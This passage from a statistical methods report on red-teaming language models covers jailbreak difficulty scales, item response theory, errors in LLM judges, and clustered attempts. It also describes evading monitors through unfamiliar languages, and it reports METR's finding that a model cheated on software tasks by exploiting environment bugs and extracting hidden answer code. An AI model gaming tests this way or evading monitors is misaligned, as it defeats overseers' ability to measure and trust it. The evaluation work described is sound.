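| 500 expert-guided | 385 (77%) | 231 (46%) | none |

(The press release is ambiguous about whether 385 and 231 include the random attacks, but the totals of 448 and 249 that it also reports fit only if they don't. The percentages assume that each jailbreak corresponds to one attack.)

Expert-guided attacks found at least six times as many jailbreaks as random attacks, with half as many attacks. A red team could therefore stop measuring difficulty by the number of attacks and use the family of attack as an ordered category, with random attacks as easy for the defence and expert-guided ones as hard. The categories work well on these data, because moving from random to expert-guided attacks raises the log-odds of success by 3.9 on both models that broke, even though the two differ in robustness. But this is only one step on two models, and a scale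 with more categories would have more steps whose size could differ between models.

Panfilov and colleagues found a less stable ranking, which changed with the robustness of the target. They compared four published attack methods, PAIR, TAP, PAP and Crescendo, using the same number of queries for each. PAIR and TAP succeeded more often overall, but less often than PAP and Crescendo on the more robust targets.

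An analyst who numbers the families 1 to 5 and treats the numbers as difficulties also assumes that each step changes the log-odds by the same amount. Giving each family its own constant in the regression avoids this assumption. The analyst then gets a detection probability for each family but cannot estimate d90, because there is no difficulty scale on which to interpolate between families.

A family label also ignores what the attacker asks for. The same technique can fail with a request about weapons and succeed with one about insults. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, from an industry consortium, separates the two by sending requests with and without an attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines the gap as

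$$RG = NVR_{\text{baseline}} - NVR_{\text{attack}},$$

where $NVR$ is the share of responses that don't violate the safety policy.

The difference between the rates of safe responses with and without a technique depends on the starting rate. If a technique lowers the log-odds of a safe response by 2, a system that starts at 98% falls to 87%, one that starts at 80% falls to 35%, and one that starts at 20% falls to 3%. The differences are 11, 45 and 17 percentage points. Subtracting log-odds instead gives 2 in all three cases, so it comes closer to measuring a property of the technique itself.

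### Human time and skill

METR's time horizons use the time a skilled person needs to do the task that the AI model is attempting. The equivalent for a detection curve is the time a skilled reviewer needs to recognise the attack, which may be unrelated to how long the attacker took to write it. A team can measure the reviewer's time before testing the detector, and timing leaves little room for disagreement, although reviewers differ and some never notice the attack.

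AISI grades its cyber tasks, in which the AI model is the attacker, by the time and skill a person would need to complete them. The skill levels are in a sensible order, since models do worse on the higher ones. By late 2025, the best models completed on average half of the tasks suited to an apprentice with under a year's experience, while models had only just begun to complete tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience. But AISI's task times are experts' estimates, so they have the same problems as other expert ratings.

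Human time is also a doubtful measure of difficulty when people and programs find different things hard. A reviewer may need an hour to read a message in an unfamiliar encoding that a detector can decode at once, but may easily recognize a veiled threat that the detector misses. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI models barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, which suggests that the relationship between human time and difficulty for models isn't smooth even within one kind of work.

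### The attacker's capability

A model's benchmark score is available before any attack takes place. Panfilov and colleagues take the log-odds of the attacker's and the target's scores on MMLU-Pro and subtract the second from the first to get a capability gap $\delta$. Their median fit across targets is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR}) = 1.73\,\delta - 0.79,$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. For an attacker that scores 62%, this predicts a success rate of about 71% against a target that scores 38%, 31% against one that scores 62%, and 7% against one that scores 82%. These rates are for the most successful of the four methods, and they count a harmful request as answered if any of up to 25 tries worked.

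Changing the target shifts every attacker's gap by the same amount, so the scale must rank attackers in the same order for every target. However, equal gaps don't always mean equal success. Four early Llama models were much more robust than the curve predicts, probably because of how Meta trained them for safety. Without those four, a target's MMLU-Pro score accounted for 83% of the variation in the highest success rate against it.

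AISI found almost no such relationship in a public contest between human attackers and AI models, where a model's score on GPQA, another general benchmark, accounted for only 9.7% of the variation in robustness. According to AISI, robustness depends mostly on how much work the developer puts into safeguards. Panfilov and colleagues gave all targets the same safety instructions and tested them with automated attacks, which may partly explain why the results differ. A capability gap might therefore work as a scale among models with similar safeguards, but it would mislead a team that compares a model that has no separate detector with one that does.

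### Expert ratings

Experts can rate any type of attack before anyone runs it. Bryant, who works on the security of weapon systems, lists the weaknesses of such ratings in *Predicting Cyber Attack Probability using Probabilistic Attack Trees* (2025). Experts are usually overconfident, and they give different answers to the same question on different days. On a scale from 1 to 5, they can argue at length about whether something is a 3 or a 4, even though neither number has a definite meaning.

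Expert estimates of difficulty can also all be wrong in the same direction. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test network, with help from the security company SpecterOps and a review by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Part of the error came from a misconfigured router, which, according to Help Net Security, let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The network was therefore easier to attack than its design, and a difficulty rating based on the design would be too high.

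Bryant proposes asking experts about combinations of features and fitting a model to their answers. In one example, he describes an attack on a component by the attacker's goal (five options), the component's robustness (three) and the quality of its engineering process (three). Experts estimated the probability of success for each of the 45 combinations, and a linear regression on their answers gives an estimate for any component. An earlier version with more features needed 720 questions, which was impractical. Bryant cites research showing that such models are usually more accurate than the same experts' direct judgements, because the regression averages out the experts' inconsistency.

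A red team could do the same with features of attacks, such as their length, their language and whether they disguise the request. The questions should hold the defence constant. Two of Bryant's three features describe the target, which is fine for predicting success, but including such features in a difficulty scale would mix in the strength of the defence.

### Estimating difficulty from many defences

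Item response theory estimates difficulty from results instead of judgement. Its simplest form, the Rasch model, gives the probability that a defence resists an attack as

$$\Pr(\text{resist}) = \operatorname{logistic}(\theta - b).$$

Here the logistic function turns log-odds into a probability, $\theta$ is the defence's ability and $b$ is the attack's difficulty. A defence with an ability of 1 resists attacks of difficulty 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 73%, 50% and 27%. The same formula works for detection if the team records flagged attacks instead of failed ones.

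The data are a table of which defences resisted which attacks. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that make the table most probable. An attack that beats strong defences gets a high difficulty $b$, and a defence that resists hard attacks gets a high ability $\theta$. Adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so analysts fix the zero point, usually at the average ability. Defences tested against different sets of attacks are still on the same scale if those sets overlap enough.

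The estimated $b$ can then serve as $d$ in a detection curve. On the defences used for the estimates, the log-odds fall by about one for each unit of $b$. If a new detector also has a slope near 1, the scale suits it. A slope near zero means that whatever made the attacks hard for the other defences has little effect on this one.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the theory to 192 language models and eight benchmarks with about 5,000 prompts. Most of the prompts are plain harmful requests, and some are harmless requests that look harmful or questions that test truthfulness, so the study says more about the method than about jailbreaks. They found that the Rasch model was too simple. They used a version with a second number for each prompt, its discrimination $a$:

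$$\Pr(\text{resist}) = \operatorname{logistic}\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

A prompt with high discrimination separates safer models sharply from less safe ones. Discrimination varied by a factor of roughly ten within each of the eight benchmarks, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination in every one. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) chose the same item response model for the same reason in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*.

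Unequal discrimination means that the order of difficulty can depend on the defence. In the following invented example, attack X has $a = 2$ and $b = 0$, and attack Y has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.5$:

| | Weak defence ($\theta = -1$) | Strong defence ($\theta = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Resists attack X | 12% | 98% |
| Resists attack Y | 32% | 68% |

Attack X is harder for the weak defence and attack Y is harder for the strong one, although Y has the higher $b$. A single difficulty number can give the same order of attacks for every defence only if the attacks have equal discriminations. When discriminations vary as much as they do in these benchmarks, a red team can restrict its test to attacks with similar discriminations or treat the ranking as approximate.

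Discriminations are also hard to estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used half of the models to choose the 25 most discriminating prompts in AdvBench. On the other half of the models, those prompts were only 28% as discriminating, because chance had inflated the original estimates. Adding prior assumptions about plausible values raised the figure to 68%.

### Circular difficulty

Difficulty scores estimated from test results can fit those same results misleadingly well. Suppose a detector flags every attack with a probability of 50%, so that no attack is harder than another. The red team tries 100 attacks five times each and sets each attack's difficulty at twice the number of times the detector missed it. The scores can then range from 0 for attacks caught all five times to 10 for attacks missed all five times, even though the differences are due to chance.

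A logistic regression of the 500 results on these ratings gives a slope of about 0.49, roughly nine standard errors from zero, and a d90 of about 0.5. The team would have a convincing detection curve even though the results were coin tosses.

If difficulty ratings based on one detector's results reflect only chance, they won't predict the results of new attempts with the same attacks. But even ratings that reflect a real pattern describe only that detector. Its tendency to miss certain attacks gives no reason to expect another detector to miss them too.

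The better remedy is to estimate difficulty only from defences other than the one under test. For the coin-toss detector, these difficulties would be unrelated to its flags, so the fitted slope would be close to zero. Stanford AIMS Lab recommends building a bank of attacks with difficulties estimated once on a set of models. Later tests, including those of new defences, can then draw attacks from this bank.

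Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how well this carries over to new models. They estimated each prompt's properties from 75% of the models, used those estimates to choose short tests for the remaining 25%, and repeated this with 20 random splits. On three of the eight benchmarks, choosing about ten prompts one at a time to suit each new model gave estimates of its full score with 18% to 34% less error than using ten random prompts. With 50 prompts, the advantage disappeared on five of the benchmarks.

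So the estimates hold for models that weren't used to produce them, but the test was fairly easy. Alibaba's Qwen family alone supplied 36 of the 192 models, so a random split puts closely related models on both sides. Leaving out all the models from one developer would better test how the estimates hold for an unfamiliar defence. A bank of attacks also goes out of date. If a developer trains its detector on the published attacks, they become easier for that detector to catch but no easier for others.

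### Errors in the difficulty ratings

Any measure of difficulty contains some error, but ordinary regression treats it as exact. Errors in the outcome make the estimated curve less precise, while errors in difficulty also bias it toward being too flat.

The reliability of a set of ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between attacks. With a reliability of 0.6, the remaining 40% is noise. An attack rated 0 is probably somewhat harder than its rating, because many of the lowest ratings are low partly by chance. If the average difficulty is 5, attacks rated 0 have an average true difficulty of 5 − 0.6 × 5 = 2, and attacks rated 10 have an average of 8.

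To a first approximation, this multiplies the slope by the reliability. The worked detection curve has a slope of 0.691, which shrinks to

$$0.6 \times 0.691 \approx 0.41.$$

The curve still passes through 50% at the average difficulty of 5, so the apparent d90 is 5 − 2.197/0.415, or about −0.3, instead of 1.8.

| Difficulty | Detection by true difficulty | Apparent detection by rating |
|---|---|---|
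| 0 | 97% | 89% |
| 2 | 89% | 78% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 11% | 22% |
| 10 | 3% | 11% |

The errors make the detector look worse than it is against easy attacks and better than it is against hard ones.

The real distortion may be greater, because the approximation uses only the average true difficulty behind each rating. The true difficulties vary around that average, and averaging an S-shaped curve over them flattens it further. If they vary as much as values spread evenly from 0 to 10, a standard correction gives a slope nearer 0.33 and a d90 near −1.7.

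Whether the flattening matters depends on the claim being made. A team that only wants to predict the detection rate for further attacks from the same source, rated by the same people, should use the flattened curve as it is. But two teams that test the same detector with ratings of different quality will report different values of d90, and a reader could easily attribute the difference to the detector instead of the ratings.

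A team can estimate reliability by having two people rate the same attacks independently and calculating the correlation between their ratings. Averaging the ratings of $k$ people raises a reliability of $r$ to

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r},$$

so three raters turn 0.6 into 0.82 and bring the apparent d90 back up to about 1.1 in the simple approximation. Dividing the fitted slope by the reliability also corrects the bias, but it widens the confidence interval, and the result is only as good as the estimate of reliability. Averaging does nothing about errors that all the raters share, such as a belief that elaborate attacks are always hard to detect.

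Difficulties estimated with item response theory also contain error. Each defence in the calibration contributes at most 0.25 units of information about an attack's $b$, so with $m$ defences the error variance is at least about $4/m$. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, six defences give a reliability of at most 0.6, and a reliability of 0.9 requires at least 36 defences. Few red teams have access to that many different defences.

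### When defences disagree

More raters and more defences don't help if an attack is systematically hard for one defence and easy for another. AISI gives the example of an attacker who converses with a capable AI model in a language that its weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. The attack is very hard for that monitor but may be easy for one that knows the language. Similarly, the pictures made of keyboard characters that Waibl and colleagues tested were much harder for general-purpose models than for specialised detectors, although the general-purpose models did better on some other tasks.

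A single number cannot describe the difficulty of attacks that test different abilities, as a model with two abilities shows. Suppose defence A has an ability of 2 against disguised requests and 0 against long conversations, and defence B has the reverse. Against a disguised request of difficulty 1, A succeeds in stopping the attack 73% of the time and B 27%. Against a long conversation of difficulty 1, the figures swap. On average, the two defences stop each attack 50% of the time, so a one-number scale gives both attacks the same difficulty, although neither defence stops either attack at that rate.

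Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found signs of this in their data. They estimated each model's ability separately on each of the eight benchmarks and looked for common factors. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three 77%. Some of this is to be expected, since a model that refuses more harmful requests often refuses more harmless ones too. But Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, and they fell under different factors that were almost unrelated. Do-Not-Answer was grouped with a truthfulness test.

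The three factors may also partly reflect differences in how the benchmarks score the safety of a response. The four benchmarks in the largest group all use a language model as the judge. The two in another group search for particular words, and the two with Do-Not-Answer use other kinds of trained classifier.

An analyst can check whether the relative difficulty of attacks depends on the type of defence by estimating the difficulties separately from two groups of defences, such as specialised detectors and general-purpose models. If the points lie close to a line when one set of estimates is plotted against the other, one scale works for both groups. Attacks far from the line are harder for one group than for the other, even after accounting for any general difference in ability. Test designers call this differential item functioning and usually remove questions that show it. A red team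 should keep such attacks and analyse them separately, because an attacker will look for them.

For a single new defence, the analyst can use a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable the defence's pattern of results is, given its overall ability. A defence that fails against many easy attacks but resists hard ones gets a poor score. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the statistic to look for models that changed their behaviour during a test. At a threshold that would flag 10% of normal models, it flagged over 90% of the models they had told to be extra cautious on only some requests, but 35% of those told to be cautious throughout. General caution raises a model's ability without much affecting which requests are hard for it.

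If the defence fits the scale badly, the team can fit a separate detection curve for each type of attack, using difficulties estimated from defences that work similarly. This takes more attempts and gives a d90 for each type, such as disguised requests or long conversations, but no single figure for the detector as a whole.

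## Errors in judging whether an attempt succeeded

Red teams rarely read every response themselves. In most large tests another language model acts as the judge, and the methods so far have taken its verdicts as correct. A judge can miss a real success or count a failure as a success. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it recognises, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures it wrongly counts. (This FPR belongs to the judge. The detector has a separate one, for harmless inputs.)

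If the attack success probability is $\alpha$, the expected observed rate is

$$E[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose 0.5% of attacks succeed, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. Out of 10,000 attempts, 50 succeed, and the judge labels 45 of them correctly. It also labels 199 of the 9,950 failures as successes. The team therefore reports 244 successes, a rate of 2.4%, almost five times the true rate. More than 80% of the reported successes are false positives, even though the judge labels about 98% of all attempts correctly.

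The bias changes direction at higher success rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that false positives and false negatives cancel when the true success rate equals FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is about 17% for this judge. The observed rate is too high on average when the true rate is below that point, and too low when it is above.

Judge errors also distort the results of tests in which no attack succeeds. If all 520 AdvBench prompts fail, this judge will still report about ten successes. A judge with a low TPR can instead report no successes when some attacks worked. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in AI agents that handle transactions, and argues that a reported rate of 0% sets no limit on the true rate unless people have measured what the judge misses. If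 the TPR is known to be 20%, the upper bound on the success rate after 520 reported failures rises from 0.57% to 2.9%.

### Inverting the formula

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, solved it by rearranging the formula:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

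In the example, this gives (0.0244 − 0.02)/0.88 = 0.005, the true rate. But the team has to estimate the FPR too, by having people label some attempts and comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts. If they find 200 real failures and the judge had counted four of them as successes, the estimated FPR is 2% and the corrected rate is 0.5%. With three false positives instead of four, the corrected rate would be 1.1%, and with five it would be slightly below zero.

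The approximate variance shows where the trouble comes from:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\alpha) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\alpha)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \alpha^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}$$

Here $p$ is the observed rate in $n$ attempts, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of real failures and real successes with human labels. With 10,000 attempts, 200 labelled failures and 50 labelled successes, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, more than twice the rate being estimated. Almost all of it comes from the middle term, so running more attempts would hardly reduce it. The denominator also matters, because a judge with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 50% multiplies every error in the observed rate by ten.

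Published corrections regularly give imprecise or even negative rates when the false-positive rate is estimated from few cases. In an example from *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026), 5.3% of a group of pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points because the test's false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated the judge's false-positive rate on one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset fell below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero, which is a sensible convention, but a zero obtained this way doesn't show that attacks never succeed.

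Lee and colleagues also ask whether the human labels would be better used to estimate the success rate directly. Even with unlimited judged attempts, a judge that is right 95% of the time on both successes and failures gives a better estimate than human labels alone only when the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. A judge that is right less than about 85% of the time on both never does. The correction therefore works worst when successes are rare, which is when a red team most needs it.

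When few attempts are judged successful, a simpler remedy is to read every attempt that was. In the example, the team would read the 244 attempts judged successful and confirm 45, so at least 0.45% of all attempts succeeded. It would still have to sample the other 9,756 for missed successes. If it read 299 of those and found none, the 95% upper bound on the share of the 9,756 that succeeded would still be 1%.

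### Equal accuracy, different success rates

If a judge made the same errors on every system, comparisons between systems would at least come out in the right order on average. Chouldechova and colleagues give an invented example in which it doesn't. Attacks on systems A and B both succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. Yet the expected observed rate is 46% for A and 60% for B. Working backwards from these figures gives the error rates:

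| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | True rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 50% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 50% | 60% |

A team that reports only the judge's overall accuracy would give readers no way to see that the 14-point gap is an artefact.

The choice of judge can also reverse how real models rank. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a ChatGPT judge. In the same study, Claude 2.1 often gave a particular kind of safe response that both judges misclassified as harmful, which rarely happened with other models.

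*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four widely used judges with human labels on responses from four open-weight models under five attack methods. On a set balanced between harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. One judge correctly labeled about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unmodified harmful requests and about 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Taking a majority vote wouldn't remove these errors, because the judges tended to fail on the same responses.

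The result is less bad than it sounds because the study collected human labels only for responses that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Still, a positive verdict can be very unreliable. By the study's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or 22% (the study's text appears to swap the percentages).

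Attack methods that generate many responses and keep any that a judge accepts are especially likely to collect false positives. One comparison multiplied each method's reported success rate by the judge's precision for that method, which is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct. The method with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after this adjustment.

Precision has to be measured on the same kind of test the judge will be used for, because it depends on the true success rate. The judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% has a precision of 98% when half of attacks succeed, and 18% when 0.5% do. TPR and FPR can carry over to a test with a different success rate, provided the judge classifies successes and failures the same way in both tests. Reusing them for another AI model relies on that assumption, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026)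 points out, and the examples above give reason to doubt it.

### What judge error does to the curve

Let $S(d)$ be the attack success probability at difficulty $d$. It rises with difficulty. The curve that a team sees is

$$P_{\text{obs}}(d) = \text{FPR}(d) + \big[\text{TPR}(d)-\text{FPR}(d)\big]\,S(d).$$

The table compares two judges on a hypothetical system. The first has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% at every difficulty. The second has an FPR of 2%, but its TPR falls steadily from 95% at difficulty 0 to 55% at difficulty 10, perhaps because harder attacks produce responses in a form that it interprets poorly.

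| Difficulty | True success | Constant errors | Falling TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 12% | 5% |
| 2 | 11% | 19% | 12% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 39% |
| 8 | 89% | 81% | 56% |
| 10 | 97% | 88% | 53% |

If the rates of judging errors are the same at every difficulty, the observed success rate stays between the false positive rate and the true positive rate, even when the true success probability is outside that range. Here, the true probability is below 10% for attacks with difficulty below 1.8, but the observed rate never gets that low, so the team can't find the range of difficulties in which the system is fairly safe.

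Under the second judge, the curve reaches 50% at difficulty 6.3 instead of 5 and then turns down, as if the system resisted the hardest attacks better than slightly easier ones. A false positive rate that rises with difficulty is just as misleading. If it rises from 2% to 32%, a system that resists every attack will appear to fail more often as the attacks get harder.

The floor and ceiling have the same form as the two extra parameters in the hit/miss model, but here the team can measure them. It can put the measured TPR and FPR into the equation and estimate $S(d)$ by maximum likelihood. This keeps the estimated probabilities between zero and one, whereas correcting each band of difficulty separately can produce estimates outside that range. The team still has to include the uncertainty in the TPR and FPR in the confidence bounds, for example by resampling the labelled attempts along with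 the test results.

### Checking verdicts in each band of difficulty

Edwards and colleagues estimate a test's error rates separately for each group when the rates may differ. A red team should treat bands of difficulty as the groups and sample verdicts from every band. A pooled sample would give only one average true positive rate and one average false positive rate, which can't show whether the rates change with difficulty.

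Within a band, the team can sample positive and negative verdicts separately. Suppose the judge counts 100 successes among 1,000 attempts in the hardest band. People read 50 of those 100 and find that 30 are real. They also read 100 of the 900 judged failures and find two real successes. The estimated success rate for the band is

$$0.1\times\frac{30}{50} + 0.9\times\frac{2}{100} = 0.078.$$

The judge's figure of 10% was too high, but counting only the confirmed positives would have given 6%, which is too low. The same numbers imply a TPR of 77% and an FPR of 4.3%. Using the raw sample counts (30 of 32 successes) would overstate the TPR at 94%, because the team read half of the positive verdicts but only a ninth of the negative ones. The standard error of the 7.8% estimate is about 1.5 points, and most of it comes from the two missed successes, so any further reading should focus on attempts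 the judge marked as failures.

People who label the responses shouldn't see the judge's verdict first. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which biases labellers towards agreeing with it.

Human labels also contain errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reviewed 90 labels from hired workers and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful. A 5% disagreement rate is tolerable when half of the responses are harmful, but it could obscure a false positive rate of 2%. Having two people label each response independently and then settle their disagreements reduces these errors.

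### Prompts that aren't attacks

A test with harmless prompts can't measure whether attacks succeed, even if the judge identifies compliance perfectly. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. Each prompt was meant to request something that AI companies' usage policies forbid, but one in the adult content category asked for tips on using dating apps. Even without a jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of the prompts were counted as successes, depending on the model.

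They then compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying with one prompt would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly not violations. Many asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, such as generate campaign materials, without asking it to do so. Llama 3 replied to one of these that it could help and asked for details. The original comparison had presented a success rate above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a sign that the models were vulnerable despite OpenAI's explicit ban.

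If 40 of 160 prompts are harmless, a model that answers only those gets an attack success rate of 25%. Harmless prompts also distort the difficulty scale. Every sensible defence lets them through, so they will come out of an item response theory analysis as the hardest attacks to block.

Harmless prompts in the attack set also distort detection curves, even though the flags come from the detector's log and not from the judge. A detector that correctly ignores a harmless prompt is scored as having missed an attack. If a tenth of the prompts at the easy end are harmless, a perfect detector will show only 90% detection there, and an ordinary one may have no d90. People who know the policy should therefore read the prompts before the test. The team can report results with and without borderline prompts.

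### What counts as success

A judge's error rates are measured against correct labels, which depend on how the team defines success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the human labellers counted a response as harmful if it showed an intent to comply, even if the instructions would fail in practice or the compliance was partial and heavily caveated. A team concerned with what an attacker could achieve would label many of those responses as failed attempts, and the same judge would then have a higher FPR.

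The choice can matter more than sampling error, as METR (2026) found when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. The model often cheated on METR's software tasks, at a higher detected rate than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three rules:

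| Cheating attempts count as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The interval under the usual rule doesn't include uncertainty about which rule to use. Its upper end is 40 hours, well below the estimates under the other two rules. Changing the rule also changes the model's rank. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

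Discarding the disputed attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so it isn't a neutral compromise. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The numbers also depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, so judge error affects the results under the first two rules, as does the choice between them.

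Red teams face the same choice when an attack succeeds through a fault in the test, such as the misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy network. Break-ins that relied on the router are real successes if the question is whether an AI model can find and use such a mistake, but they are weaker evidence of how well the intended defences would hold. The team should write down its scoring rule before it sees the results, and keep full transcripts so that others can score the same attempts differently.

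## Attempts that are not independent

Two attempts are independent if knowing the outcome of one doesn't change the probability that the other succeeds. If each has a 10% chance of success and they are independent, both succeed 1% of the time. The binomial bounds, the rule of three and the likelihoods used in the regressions all multiply probabilities this way.

For a detection curve, attempts only have to be independent given their difficulty, which is a slightly weaker condition than full independence. Two easy attacks will probably both trigger a flag, but the curve already accounts for that through their difficulty.

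Red-team attempts often fail to meet even this condition:

- Repeated samples of one prompt. The model's responses vary, but a prompt that has worked once will probably work again.
- Prompts built from one template. A team may put 20 different requests into the same wrapper of text, and whatever makes the wrapper effective applies to all 20.
- Attempts by one red-teamer. People reuse their favourite ideas and have the same gaps in their knowledge from one attempt to the next.
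- Attempts that exploit one shared flaw. Attacks by different people may look unrelated but all depend on a single fault, such as the misconfigured router in AISI's test network. One repair would stop them all.
- Runs that exchange information. If automated attackers can pass messages to each other, one discovery can turn many failures into successes.

Statisticians call groups of related attempts clusters. Clustering usually leaves the observed success rate correct on average, but the rate varies more from one test to the next than it would with the same number of independent attempts.

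### The design effect

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, so that its outcome (1 or 0) has variance $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$. Let $\rho$, the intra-cluster correlation, be the correlation between any two outcomes in the same cluster. The total number of successes in a cluster of $m$ attempts has a variance made up of $m$ individual variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances of $\rho\sigma^2$ each:

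$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

If a test has $n$ attempts in equal clusters that are independent of one another, the variance of the observed rate is therefore

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The first factor is the usual variance for independent attempts. The bracketed term is the design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates that variance. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent attempts that would estimate the rate equally well.

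Suppose a team runs 50 templates 20 times each and records 100 successes in 1,000 attempts. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the effective sample size is 149. Compared with independent attempts, the standard error rises from 0.95 to 2.46 percentage points, and the 95% interval widens from 8.1–11.9% to 5.2–14.8%.

More samples of the same templates hardly help:

| Samples per template | Attempts | Effective sample size |
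|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 250 | 114 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 149 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 163 |

The effective sample size can't exceed 50/0.3, or 167, however many samples the team takes per template. Going from 20 samples per template to 100 takes 4,000 more attempts and raises the effective sample size by 14. The team would gain more by writing 20 new templates and running each 20 times, which adds 60 with only 400 attempts.

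Uneven cluster sizes reduce the effective sample size further. Suppose the team made 155 of the 1,000 attempts with each of five favourite templates and five with each of the other 45. The average cluster size is still 20, but the correct $m$ for the pooled rate is the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the number of attempts, which is 121, so the effective sample size falls to 27. Averaging the 50 template rates with equal weight raises it to 117, because the five favourite templates no longer have most of the weight. It also gives the average success rate per template, which may differ from the pooled rate if the team spent more time on the templates that worked.

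### Which attempts count as one trial

The right standard error depends on the claim. If the team wants the success rate for these exact 50 templates, only the variation between samples is noise, because the differences between templates are part of what it is measuring. The standard error is then 0.79 points, below the 0.95 for independent attempts. If the team wants the success rate for templates of this kind in general, the standard error is the larger figure of 2.46 points. The general claim is usually the relevant one, because an attacker can write a new template.

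Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 leaves the unit of analysis unclear. Its figure of four harmful cases in 328 counts prompts, but Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640. The card doesn't give the number of harmful responses, although responses are what users receive. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between four and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. The card reports that about half of the responses were affected in one of the four cases, which is a sign of strong correlation among responses to the same prompt.

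Kaur also did a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, including this card. Only one result came with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a yes-or-no harm rate, and none of the disclosures gave enough information about clustering to interpret such a rate. The developers already have the missing details.

### How large the correlation is

For yes-or-no outcomes, $\rho$ has a concrete meaning. If template $j$ has its own success probability $p_j$, then

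$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_j)}{p(1-p)},$$

where $p$ is the average of the $p_j$. At an average success rate of 10% and a $\rho$ of 0.3, the chance that a template works again after one success is 37%.

A value of 0.3 isn't extreme. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers questions whose success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, which implies a $\rho$ of one third. Miller, who works at Anthropic, also computed standard errors with and without clustering for Anthropic models on three ordinary benchmarks. The last column follows from the ratios if the clusters are of equal size:

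| Benchmark | What forms a cluster | Average cluster size | Clustered error / ordinary error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
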